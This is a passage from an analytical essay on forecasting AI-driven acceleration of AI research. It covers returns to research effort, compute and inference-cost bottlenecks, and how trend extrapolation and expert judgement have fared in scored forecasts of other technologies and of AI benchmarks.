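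| $r$ | Each doubling takes | Nine doublings, a 512-fold gain, take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer than the last | 107 months |
| 1 | the same time as the last | 41 months |
| 1.4 | 24% less time than the last | 17 months |

In the last row, which is close to Chan and colleagues' own calculation, progress ends more than ten times as fast as it began.

These figures leave out any immediate jump when AI takes over. If replacing thousands of people with millions of AI researchers made progress ten times faster at the start, nine doublings would take only 11 months even with $r$ at 0.7. With $r$ below 1, progress would slow after the initial jump, but the first year could still be very fast.

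Chan and colleagues take their values of $r$ from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which estimates $r$ for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest. The 90% interval for language models is 1.1 to 3.2, but the other two intervals extend down to 0.7 and 0.4.

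The measurements behind these estimates are crude. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers in a field to represent research effort, which leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind most language models, depends on a technique from computer vision. For software progress, they had only an average growth rate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of this progress may have come from better training data and from a few changes that help mainly at large scale. If so, some of the apparent return to research effort came from growing compute, and $r$ would be lower once compute stopped growing. Accounting for other omissions would raise $r$. Most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, as well as the possibility that one brilliant AI researcher might be worth more than any number of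 mediocre ones.

The largest adjustment concerns compute for experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research input and labour for one third. If $\sigma$ is 1, between substitutes and complements, doubling labour while compute stays fixed multiplies research effort by only $2^{1/3}$, a 26% increase. The relevant $r$ is then a third of the original estimate. Central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, and even the top of the interval for language models falls from 3.2 to about 1.1. Chan and colleagues' optimistic conclusion about diminishing returns therefore depends heavily on whether labour can replace compute, which they regard as an open question.

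### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these problems by asking about the present. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that would keep speeding up even if a company stopped adding staff and chips. It requires

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effort gained per point} \times \text{points gained from efficiency} > 1,$$

where the points are on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 points. The remaining term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. In other words, a model that is one point better has to raise total research effort by at least 15%. That extra effort would eventually make algorithms about 15% more efficient, which is worth roughly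 another point, and the cycle could continue.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual uplift per point by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI's benefit to engineers was close to zero at the start of that period. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift, which works out at about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, and they think the fourfold figure is too high.

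The real gap could be wider, because an uplift for engineers is not the same as an uplift for research as a whole. If labour makes up a third of research effort, a fourfold uplift in labour adds only about 3% per point. The gap could also be narrower, because the 9% is an average over a period in which AI tools improved a great deal. If the entire uplift came in the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 17%, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

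Their paper came out in September, before METR reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled. The two findings are compatible, since Anthropic was still adding staff and chips, and AI can make research faster without making it fast enough to accelerate further on its own. Larger models can also cause a temporary jump in progress. Wiblin noted in July that Anthropic's internal index gained about six months' worth of progress in three months with Mythos Preview, then returned to its earlier pace over the next two months, even though staff were using the new model. He suspected that the jump came from the model's size, though he had only two data points.

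### The cost of longer thinking

Automated researchers also need chips to run on. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. At half a million tokens per researcher per day, that is enough to run 20 million automated researchers. But they assume that an expert-level system would take about as much compute to run as today's models. If it needed a thousand times as many tokens, the number would fall to 20,000.

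*How well does RL scale?* (Ord, 2025) gives a reason to expect further gains to require much more compute. Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models mostly by teaching them to use longer reasoning. OpenAI's charts from the introduction of o1 showed that 100 times more compute for answering raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, Ord calculates, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more compute for answering. He estimates that a gain as large as that from one GPT generation to the next would take roughly a millionfold increase in compute for reinforcement learning.

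Developers could increase training compute enormously at first because they started with very little. Ord expects such increases to become impractical soon, leaving longer thinking as the source of most further gains from this method. A company pays for training once but for thinking every time it uses the model.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer thinking is often the more efficient way to improve results, but disputes how long the high costs will last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. After allowing for its higher price per token, the cost had fallen roughly threefold in eight months. Epoch AI puts the general decline at very roughly five- to tenfold a year, though benchmarks may overstate the abilities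 of the small, cheap models that account for part of it.

It also considers Ord's 10,000-fold figure unreliable. OpenAI's charts had few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and in another study a better algorithm more than doubled the gains from the same increase in reinforcement learning.

Ord's argument is about the cost of the most capable models at release, while Epoch AI's is about how much the same ability costs later, so they could both be right. Suppose the first system able to replace a researcher costs 100 times too much to use widely. If the cost fell tenfold each year, the system would become affordable in two years. If it fell fivefold each year, that would take just under three. High running costs could therefore delay practical automation by a few years, but probably not by decades.

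### Speed and date

Most of these limits would take effect only after automation. Whitfill and Wu, for instance, model what happens once an AI system can replace human researchers. An automated AI researcher could arrive in 2028, as forecast from a trend, yet barely speed up progress at the company that built it because the company's chips were already fully in use. Someone can therefore expect automation soon without expecting an intelligence explosion.

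Running costs are one exception, and AI's help before full automation is another. Forecasts such as the AI Futures Project's assume that AI will speed up the research needed to automate the remaining work. If scarce compute makes that help less valuable, full automation will come later.

If compute grows more slowly, the trend could weaken too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that METR's time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates between 2019 and 2025. They assume that algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, and derive that the growth rate of horizons is proportional to that of compute. If compute went from quadrupling every year to doubling, horizons would take twice as long to double.

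A slowdown in compute growth can delay a forecast substantially. Extrapolation from Claude Opus 4.6, with a doubling time of 122 days, predicted that models would reach a one-month time horizon at 80% success in January 2028. If such a slowdown began in February 2027, the date would move back 11 months, to December 2028.

Such a slowdown is plausible. Wiblin reports that the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year, while the world's AI computing capacity has been tripling. Local opposition is another obstacle, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a press report that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

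## How the two methods have done with other technologies

Most forecasts of automated AI research are too recent to score. Forecasts about solar panels, computers and weapons are older, and researchers have compared some of them with what happened. Extending measured trends has mostly done better than asking experts. These comparisons don't quite match the AI dispute between trend extrapolation and bottleneck reasoning, though, because an expert who predicts the price of solar panels may be extending a trend in her head, thinking of an obstacle, or both.

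### Experts against trend lines

The cleanest comparison concerns energy costs. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts starting from various past years with actual 2019 costs for six technologies. It tested expert elicitation, a structured survey in which specialists estimate a future cost, and four statistical methods. Some of the statistical methods extended the trend over time, as in Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Others used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The technologies were nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which make hydrogen from water, according to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of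 future energy technology costs?*, a European Commission summary.

Each forecast gave a range and a middle value. The statistical methods' ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The statistical methods' middle values were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

*A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) cites reviews finding that experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so actual values fall outside them too often. Part of the statistical methods' advantage may therefore come from their wider ranges.

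Both approaches underestimated progress for five of the six technologies, with middle forecasts higher than the actual cost. Meng and colleagues think new policies and market forces had sped up the whole energy sector, which past rates could not reflect. They also warn against generalising, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. No forecast covered more than ten years, and the costs of the six technologies were correlated, so the five misses are not independent evidence.

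The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that the experts were cautious because anyone who predicts an 80% fall in cost within ten years risks being "laughed out of the room", although the cost of solar power had already fallen that much that quickly. Using a model instead of a panel of experts doesn't guarantee better forecasts, since most models of the energy economy have also overestimated the cost of renewables, according to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*.

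### Whether and when

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, studied past forecasts about many kinds of technology. Of nine attributes they tested, only the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast looked had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate overall, and shorter-range forecasts were more accurate than longer-range ones. But experts produced the most forecasts whose events eventually happened. A delivery robot predicted by 2005 that arrived in 2015, for example, would count as having happened despite the wrong date. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are better at predicting when. They also found that events came early about as often as they came late.

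New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a related 2012 report for the US Defense Department. The report's analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055 of them. Six of the eight forecasting methods beat random guessing by a statistically significant margin.

That is a low bar, and it may not be a meaningful one. Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up study from the same researchers but was not convinced by their model of a random guess. Its *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that without a good baseline, nobody can tell skilled forecasters from those who chose easy questions. The comparison between methods has a similar weakness, because people extrapolate where they have good data, and those subjects may be easier to forecast by any method.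 Meng and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing the methods on the same six technologies.

The lack of a baseline also makes it hard to interpret the high scores for military forecasts. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, assessed predictions from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they put the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on what counts as accurate. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener did much worse with their 1967 list of 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that reviewers judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. The military forecasters may have been more skilled or made safer predictions.

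Computing is a partial exception. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were correct. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they couldn't explain why. New Space Economy suggests that such fields produce better data to extrapolate from. If so, the advantage would apply only to the parts of AI research that someone has measured for years.

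### How error grows with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far a forecaster should trust an extrapolated cost. They treat the logarithm of the cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Each year the logarithm changes by an average amount $\mu$, the drift, plus a random shock $n_t$. The next year starts from wherever the last one ended, so the shocks accumulate. To forecast, they average the last $m$ yearly changes and assume that this rate continues for $\tau$ years. If the yearly shocks have an estimated standard deviation of $K$, the expected squared error is

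$$K^2 \cdot \frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The $\tau$ inside the brackets comes from future shocks, and $\tau^2/m$ comes from error in the estimated drift (the growth rate). The fraction in front accounts for $K$ also being an estimate. When the forecast horizon is longer than the historical record, $\tau^2/m$ is the larger term, and most of the forecast error comes from the drift estimate.

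Suppose a technology's cost has halved every year on average, and $K$ is 0.3, which is typical of the computer hardware in their data. The table gives the typical error as a factor, so an error of 2 means the actual cost is twice or half the forecast.

| Years ahead | Record of 5 yearly changes | Record of 20 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.4 |

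At one halving a year, a factor of 3.8 is about two years of progress, so a five-year forecast from the short record would typically be about two years too early or too late. Actual errors were larger because good and bad years tended to come in runs. This roughly doubled the squared error, which raises the typical five-year error to a factor of nearly 7, or 2.7 years of progress.

Measuring more often would improve the estimate of $K$ but not the estimate of the drift, which depends only on the first and last points of the record. This is a problem for short records such as the fast trend in AI task length, which covered only about two years when METR measured its 89-day doubling time.

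Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies by forecasting each from points in its own past, over 6,000 times and up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew about as they had predicted as the forecasts reached further ahead, once they allowed for runs of good and bad years. Forecasts improved with longer records, up to the 16 yearly changes that they examined in detail. So discarding old data, as some AI forecasters do with everything before 2024, would usually have made forecasts for these technologies worse. It can still be right if the trend has changed. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of the cost of launching payloads into space, finds that progress sped up around 2010 and bases its main projection on growth since then.

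The test makes extrapolation look somewhat more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over their full records, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster in 1970 would not have known which to leave out. Even for the remaining technologies, forecasts more than eleven years ahead predicted slightly faster progress than occurred.

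There is also more than one way to extend a trend. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six formulas on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law did best, though Farmer and Lafond describe it as roughly tied with Moore's law. The two laws give similar forecasts while production grows steadily, but if production slows, only Wright's law predicts slower progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker make an argument like Wright's when they link the growth of AI time horizons to investment in compute.

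### Trends that met a limit

Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, rose for decades and then stalled at around 3 to 4 gigahertz in the mid-2000s. Faster chips produced more heat than computers could remove at a reasonable cost. In 2001, Intel's Pat Gelsinger had warned that if designs continued on the same path, processors would within the decade give off as much heat per square centimeter as a nuclear reactor.

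Gelsinger's bottleneck argument was successful, and it gave a date because he extrapolated the trend in heat to the point where it would stop the trend in speed. But computers kept improving in other ways. Chipmakers kept adding transistors and used them to put several processors on each chip, which helped with any work that programmers could divide among the processors.

Experts have missed other limits. Farmer and Lafond note that nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive over the period they plot, and that forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. More recently, the Clean Air Task Force (2023), an environmental group, blamed failed procurements and cancelled projects in offshore wind in Britain and the United States partly on planners who relied too rigidly on particular cost forecasts. It advised planners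 to prepare for smaller cost declines, or even moderate increases.

Some limits turn out to be temporary or less important than they seemed. In early 2021, solar prices rose because polysilicon, a key material, had become much more expensive, and Gambhir warned that prices might hit a floor. Yet a 2025 paper on energy data, *Clean technology cost projections*, still describes many projections for solar power and batteries as too pessimistic. We can't calculate a success rate for bottleneck reasoning from these cases, because people remember the limits that stopped a technology better than the ones engineers got around.

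### How far the comparison extends to AI

The target of a cost forecast is usually measured on the same scale as the data. Farmer and Lafond can estimate the chance that solar modules will become cheaper than a competing technology because both have a price. Forecasters of automated AI research have to guess what level of METR's time horizon or Epoch AI's index corresponds to automated research. The scored comparisons support extrapolating those measures a few years ahead with wide margins of error, but they don't test whether that guess is right.

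Energy forecasters face a milder version of the same problem when they infer adoption from cost. Quartz reported that solar and wind costs had fallen faster than experts expected, but that adoption had lagged because of politics and opposition from established energy companies. A forecaster could have predicted solar prices correctly and still been wrong about when solar would replace coal.

AI progress also differs from the technologies in these tests in ways that could make it harder to forecast. METR's time horizon has doubled every 196 days, which is faster than any of the costs in Farmer and Lafond's data fell. In that data, technologies that improved faster also had larger random shocks, so forecasts of AI may need a wider margin of error than the table suggests. Unlike solar panels, AI systems already do some of the research that improves them, and the energy comparison can't show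 whether this will make AI progress accelerate.

Forecasters of new energy technologies have combined expert judgement with measured trends. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* explains that experts predict costs poorly when asked directly, but can reliably judge how complex a design is and how much it must be customised for each site. Sievert and colleagues (2024) matched such ratings to past rates of cost decline of technologies with similar characteristics. When they tested the method on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, 83 to 100% of the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs.

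To make a similar forecast for AI, a forecaster would ask researchers how quickly and reliably someone can check the result of each research task, rather than when AI will be able to do it. The forecaster would then use the rate at which models had improved on tasks of that kind. METR's suite supplies such rates for coding tasks with automatic scoring, but no comparable record exists yet for choosing research questions.

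## How forecasts of coding and reasoning progress turned out

Several years of forecasts about AI in coding and mathematics can now be checked, and most of the benchmark forecasts underestimated progress. It is harder to tell whether trend extrapolation or bottleneck reasoning works better, because few forecasters recorded which one they used.

### What a fair comparison needs

Anyone can check an extrapolation later because it gives a number and a date, but bottleneck arguments often give neither. A researcher who says that models don't really understand mathematics could accept almost any later test score as consistent with that claim, so the researcher can't be credited with a correct forecast if progress is slow.

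In a fair comparison, both kinds of forecaster would give probabilities for the same quantities on the same date and write down their reasons in advance. The organisers would also score mechanical rules, such as "nothing will change" and "the trend will continue". Because a single model release can settle several benchmark questions at once, they would need many questions, including some about abilities that sceptics expect AI models to keep lacking.

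No published contest meets all these conditions. The one described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) may come closest to meeting the condition on forecasters' reasons, since its experts wrote over 460,000 words explaining their forecasts in the first three surveys. Researchers could sort those explanations by method once enough of the questions have resolved.

One common way to score probabilities is the logarithmic score. If a forecaster gave probability $p_i$ to what actually happened on question $i$, the average over $n$ questions is

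$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i.$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0. One who gave the actual outcome a 50% probability scores −0.7, and one who gave it 5% scores −3.0, so confident mistakes lower the score the most.

### The MATH contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley started a contest to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per benchmark. The table gives their central forecasts for June 2022 and the actual scores, from Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

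| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam-like questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Progress on the altered images was slower than they expected.

The small prizes, about $20 per person per question, may not have encouraged much effort. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, and that forecast did little better. The 2022 result was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

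The size of the MATH error depends on the timing of one result. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the forecasts came due. If the result had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low. Later results show more clearly that forecasters underestimated progress. The Hypermind forecasters expected just over 50% by June 2025, but the Metaculus question in Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (2021) closed six months before that date at 94.8%.

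This was hardly a failure of trend extrapolation, because MATH was new and had almost no trend to extend. A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that only GPT-2 and GPT-3 results seem to have existed at the time, and suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On one of these, LAMBADA, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Bottleneck reasoning did no better. At least one person had told Steinhardt's group that MATH was pointless because it was too far beyond what models could do.

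Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022 and graded them a year later in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The actual MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he was close on both. He ranked himself about level with the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus and well ahead of Hypermind's forecasters, but he was grading his own work and had only two questions to go on.

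Because he had published his reasoning, he could also check whether he had been right for the right reasons. Besides looking at the overall trend, he had listed specific improvements that people might make, such as training larger models, and estimated how much each would add. Most of these improvements happened. He had overlooked that larger models usually train on more data, and that the next record might come from a model with less specialised training in mathematics.

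The central question in bottleneck reasoning is whether anything under way will supply what is missing. Steinhardt answers it with his list, but the Hypermind forecasters seem to have skipped it. In 2022 their median forecast for the MMLU score a year later was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

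In June 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 questions had resolved by mid-2025.

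Four of them concerned AI in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
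| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The experts' average logarithmic score was −1.55, compared with −2.60 for the superforecasters. The olympiad question alone accounts for more than a third of the superforecasters' total penalty.

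Part of the experts' advantage may have come from following AI news. Steinhardt notes that in their first forecasts for MATH, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024. They failed to predict Minerva, which came out around the time those forecasts were due, and the experts may have heard about it sooner. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

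The institute also scored two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extrapolating the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. The median of all their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend extrapolation. This is the most direct comparison of methods in any of these contests, and it favours extrapolation.

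However, the result covers all 38 questions, most of which had nothing to do with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The "no change" rule also beat individual forecasters overall, even though it must have failed badly on the AI benchmarks. A rule's overall rank is therefore a poor guide to how well it forecasts AI progress.

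The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but machines captured 0.01 million.

An earlier set of AI forecasts also missed in both directions. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. These errors roughly cancelled out, leaving no overall bias. Some of the questions were poor measures of AI progress, such as one about a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

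### The survey for 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters had longer records to draw on. An AI Digest survey collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares them with the results. OpenAI announced its o3 model soon after the survey opened, so the table's starting scores include o3's where it set a record.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
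|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is an expert's result) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

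The forecasters did much better on benchmarks than forecasters did in 2021 and 2022. Their 80% intervals contained the result 70% to 87% of the time, depending on the benchmark, which is close to the intended 80%. But they were more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, so their success doesn't show that forecasters in general had improved. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts, and half of the group expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

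The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. The median forecast among people who answered before o3 was about 30 points too low, while those who answered afterwards were about 10 points too high, so the combined median fell between them, close to the actual result.

The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high. This was only slightly more accurate than predicting no change from o3's score, which would have been 9 points too low. Some forecasters had argued that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve.

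Among respondents who explained their forecasts, those who were too low on Cybench had often ignored the existing trend and stressed how hard the tasks were. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores in cybersecurity. On OSWorld, cautious forecasters argued that language models were weak at the visual skills needed to use a screen. Epoch AI thinks this argument was overstated, because a model can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface. The forecasters may have been right about the weakness, but they overestimated how much it would matter on this benchmark.

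Forecasts of biological and chemical risk contained a similar error. The survey's median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating in this area from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. Many respondents doubted that models could devise truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also qualify for the high rating by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met that criterion.

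In both cases, the forecasters wrongly assumed that the milestone required a particular ability, which is the first premise of bottleneck reasoning. Steinhardt's Hypermind forecasters made a different mistake and overlooked improvements that were already under way.

### Revenue

The worst forecast in the AI Digest survey was for revenue. Part of the error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the three companies' combined annualised revenue was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters who gave reasons assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling from the correct starting point would have given $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion, which was about 4.8 times the December figure.

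Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts came third in the survey, made the same mistake. She explains on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had predicted about $17 billion. She also overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. AI forecasters are usually criticized for the opposite errors, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating practical use.

Revenue is only an indirect measure of use, since it also depends on prices. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the view that models were improving only on tests. Public concern about technology grew much less than expected. Forecasters thought 2% of Americans would name computers or technological advance as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

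### Forecasts by individuals

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above 40. Seven weeks later, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she wrote that this was much too conservative. She explained that the trend since 2019 had implied slightly under 20 hours, and that she had raised this to 24 in case the recent trend was faster. Since then, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she now guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

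That one measurement was weaker evidence than it looked. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.8 hours, and Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. A seven-month doubling time would have put Opus 4.6 at a little over 6 hours, within METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra accepted that the estimate was noisy, but she had other reasons to revise her forecast. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and agents had built programs, including a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

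Cotra also listed five things that AI would probably still be unable to do by the end of 2026. One was writing a paper from scratch that was good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. That prediction is probably wrong, given the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture and the other results of 2026. She was about 80% confident in each prediction, so she expected about one of the five to be wrong.

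A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, recorded a similar error in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). He had expected models to have a time horizon about four times as long on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check as on METR's suite. He now thinks the ratio is around 20, and possibly well over 100. An agent can write its own tests for such tasks and keep fixing its work until it passes, so individual mistakes matter less.

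He nearly doubled his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. But he thinks that models' taste and judgement are improving considerably more slowly than their general ability to do tasks. Poor judgement had become the main obstacle in his own attempts to automate safety research. His forecast of the trend was too low, but the bottleneck he expected still seems to be there. Both conclusions rely largely on his own experience with the models, so they are less objective than a benchmark result.

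The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel may also have been too cautious about coding. It predicted the best score by 2030 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming tasks. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter, which means the final figure will be at least 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The institute took the result as another sign that experts underestimate benchmark progress. However, the panel disagreed widely, and a quarter of its superforecasters expected at least 60%.

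In August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a more ambitious forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", which described the next five years as a story. Collier (2026) reviewed the essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves before answering, and systems in which several AI agents check one another's work. He had also expected AI assistants to arrive properly in 2026.

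He also made substantial errors. He expected a quick end to the chip shortage, no substantially larger models in 2024, and a flood of AI propaganda that would split people into separate versions of the internet. He predicted that developers would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used problems in coding, mathematics and web research.

Kokotajlo extrapolated the growth in model size, but he got most of the sequence by asking what engineers could obviously do next with the technology they had. This method is closer to Steinhardt's list of likely improvements than to a fitted curve. Kokotajlo thinks he was partly lucky with the exact years. People also remember his essay because so much of it came true, which makes it weak evidence for his method. Judging the method would require a full set of similar scenarios from 2021, including the forgotten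 ones.

### Testing METR's trend a year later

METR's time horizon allows a simple test of extrapolation. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 60 minutes, and METR's long-run trend doubled every seven months. Extending it by a year gives

$$60 \times 2^{12/7} \approx 197 \text{ minutes},$$

or about 3.3 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was about 12 hours.

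| Rule used in February 2025 | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour |
| Long-run trend, doubling every seven months | 3.3 hours |
| Trend since 2024, doubling every four months | 8 hours |
| METR's estimate | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

The long-run trend's forecast was too low by almost a factor of four and fell below the bottom of METR's interval. The faster trend's forecast was close. Kwa and colleagues' caution about the faster trend in 2025 was still reasonable, since longer records usually give better forecasts and this is a single case in which the shorter record did better.

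The two measurements also come from different versions of METR's test. GPT-5's horizon was 1.56 times as long on the new version as on the old one. If the same ratio applied to Claude Opus 4.6, its 12-hour horizon would fall to about 7.7 hours, almost exactly what the faster trend predicted. Neither this adjustment nor METR's March 2026 correction to its fitting method is large enough to bring the measurement close to the 3.3-hour forecast.

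### FrontierMath's hardest problems

Progress in mathematics has been even faster. In July 2025, Epoch AI added a fourth tier of 50 harder problems to FrontierMath, and the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, leaving 43 problems in the fourth tier. Removing seven problems that no model had solved would have raised the original 5% score to only about 6%. Corrections to the answer key might have raised it further, since a model's right answer may originally have been marked wrong. The revision is very unlikely to explain most of the increase.

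Even Cotra's bullish January forecast was too low on this benchmark. She expected a score of about 80% on the three easier tiers by the end of 2026. For the fourth tier, she predicted whatever score matched her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index. The fourth tier's problems are harder, so that score would have been lower.

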